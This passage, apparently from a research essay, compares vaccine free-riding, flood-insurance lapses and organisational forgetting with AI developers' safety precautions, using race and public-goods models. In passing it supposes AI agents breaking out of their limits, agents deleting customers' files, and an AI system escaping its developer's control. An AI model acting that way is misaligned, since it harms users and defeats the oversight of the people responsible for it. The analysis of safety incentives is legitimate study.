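| 6 of 8 | 80 | 89% | 74% | 95% | 67% |

Players bought more shields when infection was more costly or spread more easily, as the theory predicts, but they responded less sharply than predicted. In the first version, players bought a shield about a quarter of the time even though it was never worth its price. In the last version, they bought one about 75% of the time. If players chose independently, going without a shield at that level of uptake cost them nearly 20 units on average, about four times the price of a shield, so it was not clever free-riding.

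Lim and Zhang conclude that voluntary vaccination can nearly eliminate a disease if each person benefits enough. However, their experiment leaves out most of what makes the real decision hard, since the players trusted the shield, could buy it with a click and knew the odds. It shows that people give some weight to others' protection when those difficulties are absent, but not how many people refuse real vaccines because others are protected.

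### Measles in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, vaccine uptake kept falling while measles came back. MMR coverage among kindergartners fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). The country had 2,289 confirmed measles cases in 2025 and another 2,566 by mid-August 2026, according to HealthDay's *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions hit record high, new CDC data shows*.

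Vaccination coverage at age five lags behind parents' current decisions, since most of these children were due their first dose years earlier. Exemptions, which let a child attend school without a required vaccine, reflect more recent decisions. The share of kindergartners with an exemption rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in one year, according to *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) updated in August 2026. Exemptions for religious or personal reasons account for all of the increase since 2019–20.

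Texas had its largest measles outbreak in thirty years in 2025, with 762 confirmed cases and the deaths of two children. The Texas Tribune (2026) compared measles vaccination coverage among kindergartners in the next school year with the year before. Statewide, it rose from 93.2% to 93.3%. In Gaines County, where the outbreak started, it rose by more than two percentage points, but only to 80%. Terry County, which had the second-most cases, also gained more than two points and reached almost 96%. Coverage barely changed in El Paso and Lubbock, which each had more than fifty cases. These numbers are hard to interpret because the state made the exemption form easier to get in the same period, and some city schools tidied up their records.

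Parents of babies reacted much more strongly. American children normally get their first measles vaccine at 12 to 15 months. Truveta's *Evaluating recent trends in early measles vaccinations in Texas* (2025) found that 20% of first doses in March and April 2025 went to babies aged 6 to 11 months, compared with 0.7% from 2020 to January 2025. In March, officials began recommending early doses in affected areas, so fear was not the only cause. The study covered only children who saw a doctor regularly. Their parents would probably have vaccinated them anyway, and the outbreak made them do it sooner.

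Records from central Ohio do not clearly show whether a measles outbreak leads more parents to vaccinate their children on time. *Measles Vaccination Coverage After a Postelimination Outbreak* (Martoma, Martoma and Majumder, 2025) examined the records of a large network of children's clinics there after an outbreak of 90 cases in 2022. Twenty months later, the share of children who had received their first MMR dose on time was still 53.6%. But that share covers children from 16 months to 14 years old, most of whom had passed the age for an on-time first dose before the outbreak began. If ages are evenly spread, only about one child in eight could have affected the result, so even a substantial response by parents of babies would barely change the share. On-time second doses rose by 2.3 points, though the study cannot show that the outbreak caused the rise.

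In Birmingham, England, health services ran catch-up campaigns during an outbreak in 2023 and 2024. First-dose coverage among people aged 1 to 25 rose by 1.1%, compared with 0.6% in the comparison period, a difference of 2,230 doses, according to *Sociodemographic inequalities in the epidemiology and vaccine uptake within a large outbreak*. There is no way to tell how many of those people came because they feared measles and how many because they were offered an appointment.

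### Free-riding, distrust or access?

Distrust explains the recent American refusals better than free-riding does. *The 2025 United States Measles Crisis* reports that the most common reason US parents give in surveys for refusing MMR is still the fear that it causes autism. In west Texas, health officials offered vaccination clinics early in the outbreak, but few people came. Morrison, Schroeder and colleagues report in *Notes from the Field* that many members of the close-knit community at the centre of the outbreak did not trust outside institutions and preferred to find their own solutions.

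South Carolina had a similar experience. Its school vaccination rate had fallen from 95.5% to 93.5% in five years, while the number of students with religious exemptions more than doubled (Charleston City Paper, *S.C. vaccination rates fall, spurring warnings after measles outbreak*, 2025). When measles spread, the state sent out mobile clinics, but they gave relatively few doses (The Independent, *South Carolina measles outbreak ‘accelerating’ with hundreds of unvaccinated students*). The outbreak eventually reached 997 cases, and the South Carolina Department of Public Health counted 932 of the patients as unvaccinated.

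The location of refusals is also evidence against free-riding. Free-riders should vaccinate where many others refuse, which would keep refusals from clustering, but American refusals do cluster. In Spartanburg County, where almost all of South Carolina's cases occurred, about one student in ten has a religious exemption, according to Think Global Health's *How South Carolina Doctors and Schools Are Fighting Measles*. If herd immunity against measles requires 95% coverage, then in the static game an unvaccinated child has a 75% lifetime risk of infection in a community with 80% coverage where the disease keeps circulating. Before an outbreak, parents in such a community might rely on the rest of the country to keep measles out. They can no longer rely on that once measles has arrived, yet most of the refusers in Gaines County kept refusing. Some of their children may have become immune by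 catching the disease, which would make the response look weaker than it was.

Access matters more for late vaccinations than for refusals. In the Ohio clinics, only about a third of children of Somali descent got their first dose on time, compared with more than half of the other children, but by age seven the two groups were equally likely to have had at least one dose. Martoma and colleagues think school requirements and routine visits probably closed the gap. In some large Texas school districts, including Dallas, children with missing or incomplete vaccination records still outnumber those with exemptions. Some of the children without complete records may have had their shots, but their parents didn't hand in the paperwork.

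Parents who distrust vaccines could still be free-riding. A parent who fears that a vaccine causes autism believes its risk is high, and in the game a high perceived vaccine risk and a rare disease together lead to refusal. Ntais and Talias find some support for free-riding motives in their review. To separate the motives, researchers would have to ask the same parents what they believe about the vaccine, the disease and their neighbours' choices, and then see who vaccinates when an outbreak comes.

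## Perceived risk: how protection lapses without free-riding

Flood insurance distinguishes fading fear from free-riding more clearly than vaccination does, because one household's policy doesn't protect another's house from flooding. A homeowner who cancels after a few dry years therefore isn't free-riding on the neighbours. Unless something else has changed, such as the premium or the height of the levee, the risk only seems lower.

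### Insurance sales after a flood

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked the number of flood insurance policies in American towns through 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007. The federal government sets the premiums, which do not rise after a flood and barely changed in real terms over the years for which Gallagher had figures. Flood maps and decades of flood records are public, and a flood in one year does not make another more likely the next year. A well-informed homeowner therefore learns very little from one more flood, so it should hardly affect sales.

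Gallagher compared each town with itself before and after a flood, allowing for trends in its state. The number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its old level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. When a town flooded again, sales rose and fell in the same way. Homeowners reacted as much to floods that did little damage as to those that did a lot, so they had probably changed their minds about how often floods happen rather than how much damage floods do.

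These are percentages of existing policies, not of households. A town with 100 policies before the flood had about 109 at the peak. Sales were flat in the years before a flood, so these towns lost the extra nine policies to forgetting but kept the original hundred. However, the median county had three large floods in eighteen years, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen to the original hundred in a very long calm.

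People also reacted to floods that never reached them. In towns that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded area, sales rose about a third as much as in the flooded towns, and the effect lasted six years. Stations in markets with a large flood ran more than three times as many stories about floods as stations elsewhere. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference. People also did not react more when the flood hit the county whose flood history was most like their own, although that flood should have been the most informative about their own risk. They seem to have responded to publicity, like the parents in Oster's outbreak study.

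### Fading fear or an expired rule?

Some people who buy insurance after a flood are required to do so. In *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, Kousky (2017) found that a hurricane on the Atlantic or Gulf coast between 2001 and 2010 raised flood insurance sales by 7.2%, an effect that disappeared within three years. But homeowners in high-risk areas who accept federal disaster aid must buy insurance, as Kousky explains in *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*. After she accounted for policies bought under this rule, voluntary purchases had risen by only 1.5%. Many of the buyers may therefore have insured without changing their view of the risk.

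Insurance rose in New York after Hurricane Sandy struck in October 2012. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that the increase vanished after three years inside the official flood zone, where maps put the annual chance of a flood at 1% or more, but persisted just outside it.

*Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (2024), a working paper, found that between 50% and 70% of the rise in cover inside the flood zone came from cheap group policies, which flood victims had to keep for three years to receive aid. When these ran out, owners could stay insured only by buying regular policies at much higher premiums, and most dropped their cover. Either fading memory of the storm or the higher price could explain why.

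Within 250 metres of the zone, nobody had to buy insurance, and about a third of the buildings had flooded. In a typical neighbourhood there, take-up rose from about 26 policies per hundred buildings to about 43, and it was still close to that level when the data ended in 2021. Petkov and Ortega's explanation is that many of these owners had never been flooded before and hadn't thought they were at risk, whereas people inside the zone already knew they were. Insurance was also affordable for them, at around $400 a year. This is one storm in one city, but it is good evidence that fear does not always fade quickly. An event may be more likely to change what people do for a decade if it shows them they were wrong about a risk than if it only reminds them of a known one.

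Even so, the aid rule cannot explain all of the fading. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) covers only places where insurance is voluntary. Take-up there rose by 7% in the year after a flood disaster, and the effect was gone after five years. Gallagher's dry towns lay outside the counties where households could claim disaster aid, yet sales there still rose by about 3% and then fell back. Fear probably raises sales by a few percent, which is less than the headline numbers suggest but enough to show that protection can lapse without free-riding.

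### How much should a quiet record reassure anyone?

Some reassurance after a calm period is reasonable, and the arithmetic shows how much. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5% a year and each year is independent of the others. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An organisation that runs this risk will therefore more often than not have a clean record after a decade.

The same calculation in reverse shows which yearly risks a clean record rules out. By the usual 95% standard, it rules out any yearly risk p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. For ten quiet years, the borderline case is (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26, so they rule out only risks above about 26% a year. It would take 59 quiet years to rule out a yearly risk of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%.

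Watching more companies gives a better estimate of each company's risk, but not of the industry's. If twelve companies run the same independent risk and none has a disaster in ten years, those 120 company-years are enough to rule out a risk above 2.5% a year for each company. But the chance that at least one of the twelve has a disaster in a given year could still be as high as 26%, because the industry's record is still only ten years long. The industry's risk is the one that matters for a hazard that could harm people far beyond a company's own customers.

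An accident-free record is still evidence, though. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 1%. Ten years without an accident have a 60% chance at the higher risk and a 90% chance at the lower one, so this person should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 40%. Their overall estimate of the yearly risk then falls from 3% to 2.6%. Cutting precautions slightly in response would not be a mistake, but cutting them by half would be a large overreaction.

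### Remembering everything, or mostly last year

Gallagher used two models of learning to work out why homeowners overreact and then relax. In the first, people remember every year equally. Their estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is

(S + α) / (t + α + β)

where t is the number of years on record and S is the number of those years with a flood. The constants α and β stand for what people believed at the start, as if they had already seen α years with a flood and β years without one. As the record grows, each new year changes the estimate less.

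In the second model, people discount the past. Evidence from k years ago, whether from a flood or a quiet year, counts δᵏ times as much as evidence from this year, where δ is below 1. If δ is 0.8, even a very long record never counts for more than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 years of evidence, so one new flood always has a large effect on perceived risk.

The table compares the two learners in a made-up town that floods in years 10, 20 and 41. Both start with an estimate of 5%, held as firmly as if it came from ten years of experience (α = 0.5 and β = 9.5).

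| Time | Estimate with full memory | Estimate with δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 40 | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Year 41, just after the flood | 6.9% | 10.1% |
| Year 46 | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Year 51 | 5.7% | 4.1% |

The discounting learner's estimate triples after the flood and loses nearly all of the increase within ten years. In a long calm it falls towards 3.3%, which is too low for a town that floods about once in twenty years. It never reaches zero because the formula doesn't discount the starting belief.

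Real sales look much more like the right-hand column. The full-memory model could not reproduce both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline, and the best of the versions that fitted acceptably always discounted the past.

This doesn't prove that anyone forgot, because people also move house. Gallagher simulated a community with typical American migration and assumed that residents knew only about floods since their arrival. In many versions, a model without discounting fitted the data too. The direct evidence on migration is mixed. Sales fell back faster in growing towns than in shrinking ones, but counties with many newcomers did not react significantly differently from those with few. In a company, staff turnover could have the same effect if people who remember an accident are replaced by people who don't know about it.

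### What companies do after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that companies also forget, although one might expect their written records and safety staff to help them remember better than homeowners do. They developed their theory from two accidents at NASA, the American space agency. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and tightened its procedures. In *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016), Polidoro writes that these lessons faded as avoiding launch delays became more important, and that this was at the root of the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

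Polidoro describes the change as a shift in the burden of proof. Just after an accident, an organisation will not launch anything until somebody has shown that it is safe, but years later it launches unless somebody can show that it is unsafe. The people and the written procedure can be the same under both rules, but only the second allows a launch when the evidence is unclear.

The researchers couldn't test their theory on the two accidents at one agency that it came from, so they turned to drug companies. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. An error counted as serious if, for instance, a company had to withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add a prominent new warning to its label. The researchers measured attention to safety by clinical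 trials and published articles about the trials' results, and attention to innovation by new patent applications.

After a serious error with one drug, companies ran more and larger trials, published more about them and applied for fewer patents. They also became more careful with their other products, but both changes then faded.

Drug companies resemble AI developers more than homeowners do, since they too must choose between testing a product further and launching the next one. But the fading may have causes other than a drop in perceived risk. Polidoro says that regulators, customers and the public press a company hard after an error and then lose interest. Companies may therefore have run some of the extra trials only while outsiders insisted, just as people in New York kept their group policies only while somebody insisted. Other trials may have ended because they had answered the question.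 None of the measures records what managers believed about the danger. Managers could also give safety less attention without changing their view of the risk, because they are busy with a new product or a sales target.

Some lessons from accidents last longer than others. In a study of more than 4,600 rocket launches between 1957 and 2004, described in strategy+business, organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those with a clean record. *Change at Last, but When Does Change Last* (Madsen and Desai, 2024) found that a firm's attention to a past failure depends on how complex the failure was, whether the firm was to blame and whether it still uses similar routines, which serve as a reminder. If this applies to AI, a developer that can blame an incident on a user, or that soon retires the model involved, will probably forget it sooner.

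Safer companies also have fewer failures to learn from. In the simulation Liu and Triantis describe in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, firms that emphasised safety made fewer errors but also built up less knowledge from failure. The simulation illustrates the theory without testing it, because it uses no new data and its equations assume that knowledge wears away once attention to safety drops.

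### Near misses that pass for successes

When accidents are rare, near misses often fail to keep people alert, even though they reveal a danger without the harm. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis during launch and struck one of its boosters. Atlantis returned safely, and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam from Columbia's tank broke a hole in its wing, and all seven astronauts died when the shuttle came apart on its way home.

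Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people judge near misses. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, failure or a near miss. People rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both very differently from the one who failed. They judged the decisions by the outcome, even when it was due to luck.

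In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A company's official risk estimate could therefore stay the same while its staff act as though the risk had fallen.

Airlines do better, but only when the danger is obvious. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or another airline's, and after near misses in which the possible danger was plain, but not after near misses without a clear warning. Accidents were already very rare by then, so an industry can keep learning when there is little harm to learn from, though it learns mainly from events that frighten people.

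### Do AI developers need incidents to stay afraid?

Premise 2, that the perceived benefit of a precaution depends on recent incidents, fits homeowners fairly well and may fit drug companies. AI developers differ from both because their hazard keeps changing. Gallagher's homeowners lived beside the same river every year, so they were wrong to discount old floods. But a new AI model can do things that earlier ones could not, so it is sensible for developers to discount past incidents, which may involve models they have already replaced.

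A developer that discounts old incidents should also discount old quiet years. If each release were a completely new hazard, both t and S in the full-memory formula would reset to zero each time, and the estimate would return to the starting belief however many quiet years had passed. Real models resemble their predecessors, so some of the record carries over, but a developer that reasons well should be much less reassured by ten quiet years than a homeowner should be.

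Suppose instead that a developer treats the hazard as fixed while it is really growing. Say the chance of a disaster is 0.5% in the first year and doubles every year after that. The chance of getting through the first five years without one is then 85%, and the risk in the sixth year is 16%. After those five years without a disaster, a developer that started with the belief in the table and gives every year equal weight will have lowered its estimate from 5% to 3.3%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer can be most reassured by its record just before a disaster.

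Capability tests can keep developers aware of risk without an accident, because they show what a model can do before anybody uses it to cause harm. Similarly, a homeowner who measured the river every spring and found it rising wouldn't need a flood to remind them to renew their insurance. In the imitation equation, evidence from these tests would raise b, the fear that remains when there are no cases. If tests found more dangerous abilities in every new model, b could even grow over time, which no vaccination model in the earlier sections allows for.

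News of competitors' accidents would have a similar effect. The dry towns and the airlines both reacted to other people's disasters, and the leading AI developers are few and closely watched. A company with no recent accidents of its own would probably not relax its precautions while its rivals' accidents were still in the news.

So premise 2 looks too narrow for AI developers. Their perceived risk can follow any recent evidence of danger, not just incidents. Whether that evidence keeps them careful depends on how they interpret it, and the near-miss studies are less encouraging on this point. A capability test shows what a model could do, not how likely anyone is to do it. A developer might find that its model could help with a serious cyberattack, add safeguards, release the model and see no attack. It may then conclude that the safeguards worked or that the test exaggerated the danger.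 After several such releases, the second conclusion becomes tempting, particularly for a manager who has to justify the cost of the safeguards. Cases in which an AI agent plainly breaks out of its limits are harder to explain away and, judging by the airlines, more likely than a worrying test score to change what companies do.

Test results can also be ambiguous, as Anthropic has said of some of its own. A result that is about as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one should not change a developer's estimate of the risk, which will already have fallen after a long period with few accidents. That record therefore has the most influence when test results are unclear, and under the second of Polidoro's two rules, an unclear result is enough to let the launch go ahead.

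## Who is protected when one AI developer takes precautions

A parent who skips the measles vaccine can rely on other children's immunity. An AI developer that skips a safety test gets less protection from its rivals, because their tests don't check its model. Rivals' precautions can still affect it in other ways, and those effects determine whether developers have any reason to free-ride.

### What rivals gain

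Published safety methods produce the clearest spillover. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, note that advances in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) usually influence practice across the field eventually, even if property rights restrict them for a while. They expect developers to spend too little on safety because each one pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only part of the benefit.

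But this is free-riding on research, not on safeguards. Suppose Anthropic publishes a better way to detect dangerous requests. OpenAI then has less reason to fund its own research, but it gets no protection until it builds the filter into its own products. Since the method is now free, the filter is cheaper, and OpenAI is more likely to build one. The spillover can therefore reduce spending on research while increasing use of the resulting safeguards. However, Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety work is often hard to separate from work that makes models more capable, which gives countries a reason to keep it to themselves. Companies presumably have the same reason, which limits the spillover.

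Developers also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, and that avoiding an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would preserve public trust in all developers. Regulation that follows an accident can also affect the whole industry. Three Mile Island led to safety improvements across the American nuclear industry, and a law passed after one AI developer's accident would bind careful developers too.

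These spillovers are real, so premise 3, that a precaution also lowers the risk of those who do not take it, is partly true, but they mostly protect rivals' revenue. They also mean that a careless developer bears only part of the damage it does, which is a reason to expect too little care from everyone. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes one remedy, shared residual liability, under which the other leading AI firms would share liability for the remainder if one of them caused a catastrophe it could not fully pay for. Each firm would then have a direct financial interest in how careful its rivals are. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that collective liability would make the problem more explicit but doubts that this would be enough to solve it.

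### One careless developer is enough

One developer's precautions may protect nobody from the worst harms, because another developer could still release a dangerous system. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that this could happen even if OpenAI removed every risk from its own systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that strong security at one company gives limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems, and also that developers free-ride on each other's investments in safety. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if a careful company protects others so little, its rivals have little to free-ride on.

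Which claim is right depends on the harm, and in particular on how separate efforts combine into protection:

- In a weakest-link good, everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant, just as a river floods a town at the lowest point of its levee. AI help with biological weapons fits this case, since a would-be attacker can look for the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough to be useful. So does an AI system that escapes its developer's control and does damage everywhere.
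- A threshold good needs a minimum number of contributors, and further contributions add little. Herd immunity is roughly like this. Avoiding regulation may be too, if legislators leave the industry alone as long as most developers keep to a published safety framework.
- In a total-effort good, protection depends on the sum of what everyone does. Everyday harms such as scams come closest. If a developer that hosts a fifth of AI-assisted scams halves them, the total falls by a tenth, provided that the scammers don't simply move to another model.

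The weakest-link case is a simplification for accidents, since careful developers can have them too. Suppose there are five developers, and a disaster at any of them would ruin all five. In this invented example, each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year if it is careful and a 10% chance if it is careless. A careless developer among four careful ones faces a 17% chance of disaster each year, compared with 41% if all five are careless. So the others' care protects it, as premise 3 says.

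But the other developers' care doesn't make a developer's own precautions less useful. If the other four are careful, becoming careful too lowers the chance of disaster by about seven percentage points, from 17% to just under 10%. If the other four are careless, it lowers the chance by only about five points, from 41% to 36%, because a disaster is more likely anyway. The opposite is true for a parent deciding whether to vaccinate, since the vaccine helps least when everyone else has had it. The kind of free-riding seen in vaccination therefore requires both premise 3 and that other people's care reduce what one's own care achieves.

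### Substitutes and complements

Precautions are strategic substitutes if other people's precautions weaken my reason to take my own, and strategic complements if they strengthen it. Vaccination is normally a game of substitutes, so uptake in the static game settles just below the elimination threshold.

One company's precautions do sometimes substitute for another's in AI, though the best-described case involves a supplier and its customers, not rival developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and specialist firms that adapt it to particular uses. They share the revenue, which is higher if the product is safer. If a regulator sets a low safety standard for the specialists only, the general-purpose model's builder can spend less on safety because the specialists will have to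 make up the difference. The finished product can then be less safe than with no regulation. In one numerical example, this happened in two of three fields.

Between rivals, precautions are more likely to be complements because the burden of taking them (premise 1) depends on what the other developers do. A developer that spends an extra month testing loses few customers if its rivals do the same, and many more if a rival releases first. Anthropic used this argument to defend its 2026 revision. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the shared danger that a racing firm imposes on others, and the contest with rivals. Premise 3 is about the shared danger, but the contest does more to make precautions complements.

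*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. A developer whose agents don't delete customers' files may stand out most when its rivals' agents do, which would make reliability a strategic substitute. Customers are much less likely to notice, or pay for, a test of whether a model could help a terrorist, so competition probably puts more pressure on developers to skip the precautions that matter most for preventing catastrophes.

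The danger itself can also make precautions complements. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers two parties who must each decide whether to let an AI system design its own successor. Going ahead brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does it and an expected loss of 1.5 to each party. If the risks of the two projects add up, holding back is better by 0.5, whatever the other party does. If instead the projects share one hidden danger, so that either both would end in disaster or neither would, a second project adds no risk. Holding back is then better by 0.5 if the other party holds back, but worse by 1 if the other goes ahead, because the risk is there anyway and holding back only gives up the benefit.

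Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles regardless, the other gains no safety by sitting in the dark. Both would rather nobody lit any, so it would be odd for them to end up here if they were starting fresh. Conitzer's best explanation is that they got used to lighting small candles, which were fairly harmless, and kept the habit when only large ones were available. A developer could similarly carry over habits from less capable models, regardless of how many accidents it has had.

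Vaccination can be a game of complements too. Liu and Wu (2022), in *Co-evolution of Vaccination Behavior and Perceived Vaccination Risk*, assume that people think a vaccine is safer when more of the people around them take it. In one example with an R₀ of 3.5, uptake settles at either 68% or 59%, depending on the initial levels of uptake and perceived vaccination risk. Whether precautions are substitutes or complements therefore depends on what people believe and what they lose by acting alone, not on whether the precaution is a vaccine or an AI safety measure.

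### How caution could collapse

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows why the difference matters after several quiet years. Suppose a developer's gain from taking a precaution is

b − 1 − 4(1 − x)

Here b is the felt benefit of the precaution (in the imitation equation, b stood for leftover fear), 1 is its direct cost, and x is the share of rivals who also take it. The last term is the business the developer loses to rivals who skip the precaution, which is 0 if all of them take it and 4 if none do.

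When b is 3, the gain is positive as long as more than half of the rivals take the precaution. Above 50%, uptake rises towards 100%, and below 50% it falls towards zero, so 50% is a tipping point. Suppose uptake is 80%, which gives a gain of 1.2, and several quiet years then cut b to 1.5. The tipping point rises to 87.5%, and the gain at 80% uptake falls to −0.3. Some developers drop the precaution, which makes it more expensive for the others. By the time uptake has fallen to 50%, the gain is −1.5, and uptake continues to fall towards zero.

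Suppose an incident frightens everyone and restores b to 3. Uptake recovers if it is still above half. At 40% uptake, the gain is −0.4 and uptake keeps falling, even though developers are as worried as they were when 80% of them took the precaution. At 20%, b would have to exceed 4.2 for uptake to rise. An incident that could have kept a precaution in use may therefore not be enough to restore it after most developers have dropped it.

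The vaccination game corrects itself, because falling uptake brings back the disease, which makes the vaccine worth taking again. In the example with complements, falling uptake makes the precaution less attractive, but the example leaves out a possible correction. The forum post *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that more safety work leads to fewer warning signs, while incidents raise awareness of the risk again. If so, b would rise as uptake fell. This could stop the collapse, but only if b rose faster than the competitive penalty, which grows by 0.4 for every ten points of lost uptake. The post also argues that the right level of effort keeps rising as AI systems become more capable, so developers may need to do more just to keep up with it.

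When precautions are complements, high uptake can also keep them in use. At 95% uptake, the gain from taking a precaution is still positive when b is only 1.5, so developers who are no longer very worried keep taking it because almost everybody else does. After a long period with few accidents, uptake may therefore not fall at all, or it may fall almost to zero.

With few developers, one company may determine which of these outcomes occurs. Each of the twelve companies that METR counted has eleven rivals. With b at 1.5, a precaution is still worth taking if one rival drops it, because ten of the eleven (91%) still take it. If a second rival drops it, the share falls to 82% and the precaution is no longer worth taking. This calculation treats all rivals as equally important. In practice, losing one rival might be enough to make the precaution not worth taking, if it was the company that the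 others most feared losing customers to.

### The race in theory

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a contest in more detail. Developers advance over a series of rounds towards a large prize, such as dominance of a market. A developer that follows safety precautions pays a small cost and advances one step per round. One that ignores them pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1, but it risks a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. The chance of disaster is d for a developer that ignores precautions in every round, and half of d for one that ignores them half the time.

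Developers follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the opponent's last move. They tend to imitate strategies that earn more. If the prize is close, it is much larger than what developers earn along the way, and the result depends almost entirely on s and d.

The arithmetic is short if we count the prize as 1 to a safe developer that wins alone. Two safe developers split it and get 1/2 each. The model averages earnings over the length of the race, so a prize that arrives s times sooner is worth s times as much. A careless developer that beats a safe one therefore expects (1 − d)s, and the safe one gets nothing. Two careless developers expect (1 − d)s/2 each. Both developers are better off if both are safe when

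d > 1 − 1/s

Imitation favours safety only if safe developers do better than careless ones on average when half of the opponents are safe and half are careless. This requires 1/2 to exceed (1 − d)s + (1 − d)s/2, which gives

d > 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the developers do better if both are careless. Above 78%, safety spreads by itself. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. There, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but imitation leads to carelessness. They report broadly the same results when there are more developers, or when a disaster at one developer harms the others in the race.

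The same payoffs show when safety is a complement. The table gives a developer's gain from being safe instead of careless when s is 1.5, and the share of safe opponents above which being safe has the higher payoff.

| Chance of disaster if careless | Gain from safety, safe opponent | Gain from safety, careless opponent | Safety pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.70 | −0.60 | never |
| 60% | −0.10 | −0.30 | never |
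| 70% | +0.05 | −0.23 | 82% |
| 90% | +0.35 | −0.08 | 18% |

In the 20% row, safety is a slight substitute, since a developer loses slightly more by being safe when its opponent is also safe. In the other rows, it is a complement. The last two rows also have a tipping point, which is the uptake needed to sustain safety. If quiet years led developers to lower their estimate of the danger from 90% to 70%, the tipping point would rise from 18% to 82%.

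A developer that believed carelessness carried a 70% chance of disaster would probably need little persuading to slow down. But the range of risks in the dilemma zone depends heavily on how much time carelessness saves. If carelessness makes a developer only 5% faster, the zone begins at a risk of about 5% instead of 33%. The model also counts only the developers' own payoffs, so when it treats carelessness as better for everyone, it leaves out the public. When the prize is far away, earnings along the way matter more than speed, and safe strategies win at a 60% risk, whereas carelessness wins at that risk in a short race.

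*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When this risk is low, a firm earns more by racing, even if its rival would have kept to a safe pace. When it is high, a firm earns more by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. At levels of risk in between, the firms can end up either both racing or both keeping to a safe pace. Each would prefer that both slow down, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.

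In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this middle zone runs from 0.5 to 1 on their measure of risk, and the actual risk is 0.9. A firm with a small lead earns about 1.5% less if it slows down while its rival races than if it races too. If both firms came to believe the risk was 0.4, they could no longer sustain a safe pace. If an incident then brought their estimate back to 0.9, a safe pace would be possible again, but so would continued racing, and nothing in the model would move them from one to the other. Only a risk above 1 rules out a permanent race. This scenario applies their result to fading fear, which they did not study; they assume that firms know the true risk.

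They also found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms see each other's progress only when a model is released, a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Publishing test results may therefore help sustain other precautions by showing firms that no rival has gained a lead.

### Promises with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) asked whether promises could get developers out of the dilemma zone. In their version of the race, two developers can agree in advance to be safe, and the agreement holds only if both sign. A developer that signs and then cheats is punished with a loss of speed, either by its partner, which also loses some speed, or by an outside institution. A developer that refuses to sign can be careless without being punished.

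These agreements made safety much more common in the dilemma zone without suppressing risk-taking where developers in the model do better by taking risks. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers signed, kept their word, and punished cheats. They skipped precautions when competing with developers that refused to sign, so refusing gave no head start over them. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that signed and then cheated survived.

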